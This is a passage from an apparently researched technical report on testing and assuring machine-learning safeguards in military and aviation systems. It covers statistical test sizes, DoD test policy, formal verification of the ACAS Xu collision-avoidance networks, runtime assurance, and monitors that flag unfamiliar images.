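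Despite these arguments, the truck's detector could still get useful credit from testing. A test range could plausibly produce the evidence for a claim of one miss in 1,000 encounters, which is a million times weaker than a claim of one in a billion. The main difficulty at that level is making sure the encounters are realistic. Butler and Finelli also calculate that a system that receives one input a month could meet their strict requirement after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A safeguard that acts rarely might also be tested faster than it is used, but only if someone can produce realistic encounters that quickly and check every result.

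### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a detector before they test it. Bayesian methods let them express that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, and update it after each result. If the prior treats all miss rates as equally likely, they need 2,994 clean encounters, almost the same as before, to be 95 percent sure that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. If they also accept 2,000 clean encounters from an earlier program as fully relevant, they need only 994 more. If they count each earlier encounter as half an encounter, they need 1,994 more.

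No calculation can determine whether full or half weight is right. The earlier detector may have used a different camera or been used at a quieter depot, and someone has to judge how much such differences matter.

A prior can also describe a specific worry. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that the detector misses one person in 10,000, and a 10 percent chance that it has a blind spot and misses one in 100. A detector with the blind spot would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 realistic encounters without a miss. If the detector does so, the probability that it has a blind spot falls from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent.

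But if the blind spot affects only people in snow, and the team tests in summer, both kinds of detector are equally likely to pass. The probability of a blind spot stays at 10 percent whether the team runs 300 encounters or 300,000. Bayesian methods make good use of relevant evidence, but they can't supply evidence about untested conditions. They also can't protect a team that never thought of the blind spot and so gave it a probability of zero.

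### Simulated people and real misses

A simulator can simulate a child stepping in front of a truck at dusk in heavy rain thousands of times a night, without endangering anyone. It can also repeat an encounter with only one detail changed, such as the color of a coat, to find what makes the detector fail. Software can also generate synthetic images of rare scenes to add to the training data.

A run of 2,995 simulated encounters without a miss supports a claim only about the miss rate in the simulator. Simulated rain may lack the glare of real rain, or simulated people may all have unusually sharp edges. The National Academies call this difference between training and use "sim-to-real shift." It is harder to notice if the same software generates both the training and the test images, because a detector can then pass the test by learning the software's quirks.

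Engineers can check the simulator by staging real encounters, recreating each one in simulation and comparing the results. A disagreement is dangerous when the simulated detector catches someone the real one misses. If the engineers have no other argument for the simulator's accuracy, the same formula applies to these disagreements. They need 2,995 matched pairs with no such disagreement to show that it happens in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, so the simulator doesn't reduce the number of real encounters needed for that level of proof.

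Engineers may need fewer tests if they can validate the system's parts separately, for example by measuring how the camera responds to rain and how quickly the brakes act. The argument then depends on those parts working together as the engineers expect.

Simulated failures are more convincing than simulated successes, because even thousands of successes leave the simulator's accuracy in question. If the detector misses a crouching person in simulated smoke, the team can repeat that scene on the range, where a single miss confirms the problem.

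### Testing again after retraining

According to the National Academies, a safety-critical system in an open world must detect new kinds of objects, and its engineers must collect data on them and retrain the model. A detector that never learns about snow camouflage becomes less safe when soldiers start to wear it. But retraining the detector makes earlier tests weaker evidence that it is safe, because even small changes to data or parameters can greatly alter a system's behavior.

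Regression testing recovers some of that evidence. If the team recorded the original 2,995 encounters, it can run the new model on the recordings in minutes and check whether the model still detects everyone. If the old model missed fewer than one person in 1,000, and the recordings show that the new one misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the people the old one detected, then the new model misses fewer than two in 1,000 overall. However, confidence that both claims are true may be as low as 90 percent.

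Recordings can't show how the new model performs in scenes that nobody filmed. They are also of limited use for questions of timing, because if the new model brakes earlier, the camera would have recorded different images from that moment on.

The recordings become weaker evidence that a detector works as developers reuse them. A bad detector might have a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If developers try 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Training on the recordings is worse, because the model can then pass by fitting those particular scenes. The team has to keep some recordings away from the developers and regularly add new ones.

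### A score for the model or a test of the truck

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on labeled images. A safety engineer also needs to know whether a truck using the model stops in time when the lens is muddy, the brakes are worn and the operator has learned to expect false alarms. The National Academies find gaps in both kinds of evaluation, with the larger gap in evaluating the complete system in its real surroundings. They report finding little guidance in academic work, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate machine-learning components once they are integrated or in service.

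Researchers have mostly studied how systems perform in expected conditions. They have begun to study small departures from the training data, but have largely neglected how a system recovers from something unexpected. The National Academies conclude that closing these gaps requires a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

They suggest dividing the conditions of use into a catalog of scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with a stricter target where a mistake could do more harm. For the truck, separate targets would prevent thousands of easy daylight encounters from hiding a high miss rate at night. A separate team would specify and collect the test data. Testers would also alter irrelevant details, such as the background, to check that the model isn't relying on them.

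If the catalog has 200 scenarios and the program wants to show a miss rate below one in 1,000 in each, it needs 599,000 encounters without a miss in total. For a miss rate below one in 50, it needs 29,800. A program will probably have to reserve the strict targets for the few scenarios in which a miss could kill someone.

Some of the assumptions would remain untested even then. Engineers test whether a model can recognize that an object is new to it by withholding some known objects during training and presenting them later. This test works only if the withheld objects resemble the new ones the system will meet in use, which nobody can check beforehand. The National Academies judge overall that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they give too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance. That judgment is persuasive for a detector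 that has to work everywhere without help, but less so for a program that claims modest credit in a few well-tested scenarios.

### The Department of Defense's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 9, 2024, addresses several of these problems. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic military use, and live-fire testing, which checks how well it survives attack and how lethal it is.

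The manual requires an independent set of test data that has no examples in common with the data developers used, and testers must never give it to developers. The set must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data, and it should grow over time. It may be partly or wholly synthetic, but test plans must identify which data are synthetic. Any simulation that supplements live tests must go through the department's verification, validation and accreditation process.

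Test plans must also explain when and how often developers retrain the model, and what regression testing each change requires. Testing continues after the system enters service. Test organizations have to help detect changes in the incoming data and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. In a safer mode, the truck might drive at walking pace with the rangefinder in control.

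These rules deal well with reused test data and outdated evidence. They don't set a minimum number of encounters or a confidence level, so a program could comply by testing 150 encounters or 150,000. The manual focuses on supervised learning, which would include the truck's detector. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

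The department has since added guidance on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. It published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) in February 2025 and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September. GAO has recommended broader changes to the department's test policies, including involving testers earlier and making more use of digital twins, which are computer models of particular machines. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five.

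### A smaller test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, has since lost much of its capacity. It oversees the testing of major weapons independently of the military services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office then had 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth's memo described the functions he was removing as redundant or not required by law, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

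GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of staff cuts at the Pentagon's weapons testing office. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites GAO's finding that the office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing or been canceled. But the remaining staff told GAO that they were responsible for more programs, often outside their expertise. GAO also found that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. It identified a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented problems, but did not confirm a case in which this had happened.

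The oversight list matters for an AI safeguard because the office must approve any exceptions to the manual for programs on the list. A program outside the list must still follow the manual, but its choice of test data and the size of its test receive less independent scrutiny.

Outsiders also have less information about weapons testing. By August 2026 the office had removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defense official said the department worried that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US military weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publishing the reports helps ensure the department fixes critical deficiencies before they injure or kill service members.

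## Proving a neural network safe: aircraft collision avoidance

A test covers only some of the situations a safeguard could face. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that software meets a requirement for every input within stated limits. Researchers often apply it to ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid hitting another aircraft. As with the truck's detector, the learned component is the mitigation, but it takes in a few numbers, such as distance and speed, instead of an image.

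### From a table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu began as a very large table that scores five possible advisories for each situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven inputs that describe a situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the direction to the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
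- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn; weak left and weak right, which are turns at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, which are turns at 3 degrees per second.

The table has 120 million entries with five scores each. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version under about 120 megabytes that would fit on older ones. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, and it needed only 2.4 megabytes.

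The network's preferred advisory differed from the table's in about 2 percent of entries. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network still had fewer near midair collisions, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute such gains to the values between entries, where the network's scores change smoothly while the table uses the nearest entry.

But the network took 50 times as long to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network needs only the other five inputs. It has six layers of 45 units and about 11,000 adjustable numbers, so the 45 networks use about as much memory as the single large one.

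The first set of small networks had 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for an updated table. Changes to the training lowered the rate to 1.45, but the networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Even millions of simulated encounters leave gaps between the values tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to check a whole range of values at once and applied it to an early prototype of the 45 networks, each with 300 units.

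Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total; otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. Both cases are simple linear equations, and the only complication is that nobody knows in advance which one applies.

To prove a requirement, engineers use Reluplex to search for an input that violates it. For example, if the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, they search for an input with an intruder close ahead for which "clear of conflict" has the best score. Reluplex either finds such an input, which is a counterexample, or shows that none exists, which proves the requirement.

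Katz and colleagues give an example of a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input, *x*, and two units. The first unit's total is *x*, the second unit's total is −*x*, and the network's output, *y*, is the sum of the two units' outputs. Suppose *x* is the intruder's position in kilometers to the right of the drone, with negative numbers for the left. The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1, meaning the intruder is within 1 kilometer on either side.

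| First unit | Second unit | Possible values of *x* | Output *y* | Can *y* exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | *x* | No |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −*x* | No |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | No |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | No |

None of the four cases allows a violation, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range.

Two units have four combinations of on and off, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number and too many for any computer to check. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

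Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by guessing values and repairing them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities, by letting a unit's output temporarily disagree with its total. Suppose the tiny network has a different requirement, that *y* stays below 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. Reluplex sets every value to 0 and looks for a violation:

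1. A violation needs *y* to be at least 0.5, so raise *y* to 0.5.
2. The two units' outputs must add up to *y*, so raise the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's total is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so raise the total to 0.5.
4. The total equals *x*, so raise *x* to 0.5.
5. The second unit's total must now be −0.5. Its output should then be 0, and it already is.

All the values now agree, so *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample, and Reluplex has found it without checking the four cases separately. In a larger network, repairing one unit can repeatedly make the values at other units disagree. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex checks that unit's on and off cases separately. It also uses the limits on the inputs to identify some units that must always be on or always be off. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about a tenth of the units into cases, the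 rest could be resolved without splitting.

### Ten requirements

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, some on nearly all of the networks and some on only one.

| Requirement | Result | Time for finished checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
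| 3. For an intruder close ahead and approaching, the advisory is a turn | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| 4. For a slower intruder close ahead that the drone is catching up with, the advisory is a turn | Proved for 42 | 3 hours |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
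| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 | None finished |
| 8. With a large vertical separation after a weak left, the advisory is weak left or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 | 11 hours |
| 9. For a nearby intruder after a weak right, the advisory changes to strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. For a far-away intruder after a strong left, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 6 hours |

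Reluplex proved the requirement in 130 of 171 checks, found a violation in 36 and timed out in five. The finished checks took about ten days of computing.

Most of the violations turned out to be harmless. The 35 networks that violated the second requirement tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, which means the requirement was too strict. The network that violated the eighth requirement did disagree with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so they would have to repeat any proofs for that network.

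The proofs could also be wrong because Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring does not guarantee a correct result.

A more serious limitation is that the network can meet a requirement and still let the drone hit an intruder. The third requirement applies when a nearly head-on intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 960 or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The network should have given an advisory much earlier, but the requirement doesn't cover that.

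### From single answers to whole flights

The networks give a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the next set of inputs, so individually sensible advisories can together produce a dangerous flight path. For example, when an intruder is straight ahead, a left turn and a right turn may be equally good. A network that alternated between them would meet the third requirement by always advising a turn, but the drone would fly almost straight into the intruder.

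Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks in a closed loop with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed favorable conditions: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

The researchers worked backward from near midair collisions, which they defined as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, their program stepped back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the near collision. If these steps reached a situation where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, an encounter that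 began at a safe distance could end in a near collision.

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks so that they had a finite number of inputs to try. They then replayed the near collisions without rounding to check that the original networks also allowed them.

The search usually found one that did in less than a minute. In one case, the networks advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

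In a more worrying case, the intruder approached from behind while the drone was already moving out of its path, and the networks turned the drone back into that path. The safeguard itself caused a near collision, just as the truck's detector might cause an accident by braking during an ambush.

In another case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind the drone, where the angle for its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the failure.

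Bak and Tran analyzed a neural network compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype, not a fielded version, so their findings are not evidence that any fielded version is unsafe.

A limited version of the system is also provably safe. Under the proof's assumptions, no near collision is possible if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, another near collision was found. A program could therefore use the networks only in the proven speed range and switch to a verified backup outside it.

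The proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, and it checks for near collisions once a second rather than continuously. Bak and Tran argue that the installed system could include the rounding, which usually reduces performance only slightly. The system would then behave like a large lookup table again, but it would fit in the memory of an older aircraft computer.

Random simulation alone would have been more reassuring. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. When vertical separation stayed at zero, each batch produced about 17 near collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. A test of 2,995 such encounters, enough to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, would have a 97 percent chance of finding no near collisions. When the aircraft were losing vertical separation, the rate was about one in 21 million. Simulation also missed near collisions at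 higher speeds. The fastest drone in any simulated near collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

The risk matrix requires a probability, which a counterexample doesn't provide. A collision-avoidance system that fails in rare situations may still prevent far more collisions than it causes. Simulation can estimate how many it prevents and how many it causes if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Bak and Tran's random encounters were spread evenly and were not meant to resemble real traffic. The backward search is better at finding flights in which the system fails, so that engineers can fix it, and at ruling out whole classes of failure after the fix.

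### The reach of current tools

Verification tools have become much faster since Reluplex, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools tested on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on each unit's possible output. When those limits are too loose to settle a problem, it splits the problem into cases. It can run much of this on graphics processors.

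ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller problems in the competition. The set has 186 questions based on the same ten requirements, and each tool gets 116 seconds per question. Some of these questions originally took days, and some runs never finished. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing for that question, so the short limit does not show that every question can now be answered in 116 seconds.

| Problem set | Adjustable numbers in a network | Inputs |
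|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Recognizing 100 kinds of object in small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as one from ACAS Xu. But size is a poor guide to what the tools can prove, because in some of the problems that use VGGNet16, only a single pixel can change. For other problems, researchers simplified the networks so that the tools might be able to handle them. They shrank two vision transformers, a modern type of image network, to fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken versions classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The competition's object detector, the closest match to the truck's, uses images of 52 by 52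 pixels, while a high-definition camera produces images with more than 700 times as many pixels.

Verification tools can also have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Two of its problem sets have known answers so that the organizers can catch false proofs. A military program that used a proof as evidence of safety would need similar evidence that its tool was reliable.

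The problem set on mechanical parts, which Collins Aerospace supplied, is relevant to predictive maintenance. Engineers can write requirements for this task, such as an expected range for a part's remaining life when its readings fall within certain limits.

### No formula for a person

The requirements for ACAS Xu are easy to write as formulas because they concern distances, angles and speeds. "The intruder is close ahead" becomes a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and an angle of no more than 0.06 radians to either side.

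Nobody can write a similar formula for "a person is in the image", which is why the truck has a learned detector. Even for a color image of 52 by 52 pixels, the formula would have to identify every combination of 8,112 numbers that shows a person, including someone crouching in smoke or half hidden behind a wheel.

A faster verification tool would not solve this, because it would still have no requirement to check. Kroll and Berzins are concerned about missing specifications but consider some formal verification results so far useful for realistic systems. Aviation has the same difficulty with specifications. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, explains that the industry's assurance processes require explicitly specified behavior that engineers can trace to the source code.

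Researchers instead verify requirements that they can write. A common one requires the network's answer for a labeled photograph to stay the same when any of the pixels change slightly. In the competition's vision transformer problems, each color value may change by up to 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Proving this requirement could rule out some errors from camera noise or subtle tampering. But when a person moves or the sun goes behind a cloud, many pixels change by far more than that. Proofs for 10,000 photographs would cover only those photographs and nearly identical copies, so they would not cover a new image of someone walking in front of the truck.

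Another approach is to add a second network that generates the images. In one problem set, this network generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. The tools then check that an image network's estimate of the distance stays close to the chosen one. The requirement can again be written as a formula because the true distance is now an input. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so if it can't produce smoke, the proof doesn't apply to scenes with smoke. Someone also still has to show that the generated images match what a real camera records.

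Engineers can also prove properties of the parts of the system that do have formulas. For the truck, they could prove that whenever the detector reports a person within a certain distance, the software commands the brake within a tenth of a second. This proof would take the detector's reports as given, just as the ACAS Xu proofs assume that the sensors have measured the intruder's distance and speed correctly. If the detector misses one person in 41, as in the earlier example, the truck will fail to brake for that person even if the braking software is provably correct.

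## Backing up AI with independent safeguards

The ACAS Xu networks that Bak and Tran studied were provably safe in only one range of speeds, so a drone using them would need something else to take over outside that range. Arrangements like this are called runtime assurance. A verified monitor checks what a complex controller is about to do and switches to a simple backup before the machine crosses a safety limit. The complex controller may be a neural network or, as in the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a person.

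### The switching rule

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how to design such a system. In a version that checks one step ahead, the same cycle repeats several times a second:

1. The controller proposes a command, such as "hold this speed".
2. The monitor predicts the machine's position and speed at the next check if it carries out the command.
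3. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.

In symbols, *x* is the machine's current state (its position and speed), *u* is the proposed command and *b* is the backup's command. *F*(*x*, *u*) is the predicted state at the next check, and *h* measures how much room the backup would have left in a given state. The machine receives

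*u* if *h*(*F*(*x*, *u*)) ≥ ε, and *b* otherwise

where ε is a safety margin.

Suppose a truck drives toward a wall at 30 kilometers per hour, or 8.33 meters per second. Its backup is full braking at 5 meters per second squared, the monitor checks ten times a second, and the margin is 1 meter. The room left, *h*, is the distance to the wall, *d*, minus the stopping distance, *v*²/(2 × 5).

| Distance to the wall now | Proposed command | Distance at the next check | Stopping distance then | Room left | Result |
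|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Hold speed | 19.17 m | 6.94 m | 12.22 m | Allowed |
| 9 m | Hold speed | 8.17 m | 6.94 m | 1.22 m | Allowed |
| 9 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 8.16 m | 7.28 m | 0.88 m | Truck brakes |
| 8.5 m | Hold speed | 7.67 m | 6.94 m | 0.72 m | Truck brakes |

In the last row, the truck brakes from 8.5 meters and stops about 1.6 meters short of the wall.

The rule works because every command it allows leaves the truck able to stop in time, so braking is still an option at the next check, however bad the controller's next proposal is. Checking only that the truck hasn't hit anything yet would not be enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car going 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't broken any rule yet but can't avoid crashing.

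Some filters adjust the command instead of replacing it. In the third row of the table, such a filter would reduce the acceleration to just under 1.3 meters per second squared, the most that preserves the margin, and the truck would keep going. This is less disruptive than full braking, but the filter has to solve a small optimization problem at every check.

### What the guarantee depends on

The backup needs a state in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. A truck can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its backup might fly it in circles through clear airspace. Stopping is not always safe for a truck either, for example in an ambush, so a proof that the backup always stops the truck is useful only where stopping is the right thing to do.

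The monitor's predictions also have to match the real machine. If a wet road limits braking to 3 meters per second squared, the truck in the last row needs 11.6 meters to stop and hits the wall at about 15 kilometers per hour. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Designers can base the predictions on the worst braking they expect, but the truck will then brake earlier on dry roads too.

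The guarantee also applies only if the truck starts in a safe state. Unlike a wall, a person may step out 5 meters ahead of a truck that needs 7 meters to stop, and then no switching rule can stop the truck in time. With the same margin and checking rate, the truck must drive no faster than about 21 kilometers per hour to stop for anything that might appear 5 meters ahead. The monitor could enforce that limit near parked vehicles and building corners.

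### Less to prove about the learned part

If the backup works, the learned controller can make a dangerous mistake without causing a mishap. Suppose a truck's learned driving program heads for an obstacle once every 100 hours, and the monitor and brakes fail to prevent a collision once in every 10,000 of those times. The truck would then have one collision every million hours.

Testing the whole truck to confirm that collision rate would take about three million hours, or 342 years, of driving without a collision. Testing the backup separately takes about 30,000 staged demands without a failure, or 2,500 hours at one every five minutes. The program would also need a few hundred hours of driving to estimate how often the learned driver makes such mistakes. The staged demands have to resemble the real ones, which seems achievable for walls and parked vehicles.

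Hobbs and colleagues also point out that engineers can change the learned controller without verifying the backup again, which suits a model that they retrain every few months. But they caution that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. If retraining makes the driving program head for obstacles ten times as often, the truck will have ten times as many collisions, even though the backup is as good as before.

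The US Air Force has used this approach on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has flown learned controllers inside conventional safety limits. Such limits work well for an aircraft's own altitude, speed and attitude because ordinary instruments measure them. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), ASTM F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, also endorses guarding AI with conventionally engineered components.

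Backing up AI with independent safeguards makes it safer to use but doesn't turn the AI into a mitigation. The same is true of moving the AI to control category 3 under MIL-STD-882E.

### When only AI can detect the hazard

A monitor can use a map or a rangefinder to find a wall. On a road lined with bushes, it may need a neural network to distinguish a person from a branch, in which case the monitor itself depends on AI.

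Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that need only conventional components from guards that may depend on machine learning. A conventional navigation system can check whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back, so engineers can assure the whole guard by ordinary methods. A self-driving car's guard needs to know where other road users are. If it gets this information from the same learned perception system as the driving program, both will miss any pedestrian that the perception system fails to detect.

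Adding more sensors doesn't necessarily solve this. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to the timeline Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, then changed to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. As a result, the software never correctly predicted where she was heading. The sensors had detected her in time, but the method of combining their results was poor. Better methods exist now, though Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure them.

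A simple emergency brake doesn't need to classify objects because it stops for anything solid, but it protects against fewer dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the automatic brakes on current cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

Another kind of monitor tries to identify images that the detector is likely to get wrong, so that the truck can slow down. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that a monitor for conventional software can use fixed rules to catch crashes and hardware errors. But a detector can miss a person without any crash or hardware error. It usually gives a probability with each answer, but in deep networks that probability doesn't fully represent the uncertainty, so it can't guarantee a warning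 before a failure.

Many researchers instead try to detect inputs that differ from the training data. A simple monitor might record the range of brightness in the training images and flag anything much darker or lighter. Another might record the range of values inside the network when it gives correct answers, then flag any image that produces values outside that range.

However, detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as detecting wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the difference for two network designs on 27 datasets. Because they knew which images came from outside the original dataset, they could simulate a perfect detector that flagged all of those and nothing else.

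When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects the network had never learned, the perfect monitor still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases. These were errors on familiar images. The monitor missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered versions of ordinary ones.

The monitor can also reject good answers. In one example, moderate brightening reduced a network's accuracy from about 94 to 80 percent. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. One real monitor caught 75 percent of errors on average, and 77 percent when the researchers built it only from training images that the network had classified correctly.

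*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates runways for landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned limits, another checked image properties such as brightness, and the third checked values inside the network. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's results.

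| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that the network got wrong | Wrong and not rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 15.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 16.1% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% | 16.2% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 10.5% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the wrong answers, but this was only slightly better than chance. The network was wrong on 20 percent of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right in about 20 percent of its rejections. The monitors for position and image properties barely did better. Rejecting 40.8 percent of the images at random would have reduced the last figure in the table to about 12 percent, close to the 10.5 percent that the three monitors achieved.

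Dario and colleagues chose a deliberately simple image monitor and counted a runway as found only if the network located it quite precisely, so a better system could get better results. The monitor did much better on the kind of problem it was designed for. In simulated heavy fog, it cut the wrong answers that got through from 29.3 to 1.2 percent of all images. But to do so, it rejected 95 percent of the images, including many the network had gotten right. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good answers for safety-critical use.

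A truck could slow to walking pace when its monitor flags a problem. If this happens whenever there is fog, a depot might accept the slow trucks, but a convoy commander might switch the monitor off.

### Two detectors that miss the same people

A program might instead install a second learned detector and let either one stop the truck. If each misses 1 percent of people and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. The second detector then appears to make the truck a hundred times safer.

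Independence does most of the work in that calculation. If each detector misses a share *p* of people and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one detector doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. A correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same people.

| Correlation | People missed by both detectors, per 10,000 encounters |
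|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a test, doubles the number of joint misses. At 0.3, the second detector makes the truck about three times safer rather than a hundred times safer. That may still be worth having, but a program that claimed the hundredfold improvement would have underestimated the remaining misses by a factor of 31.

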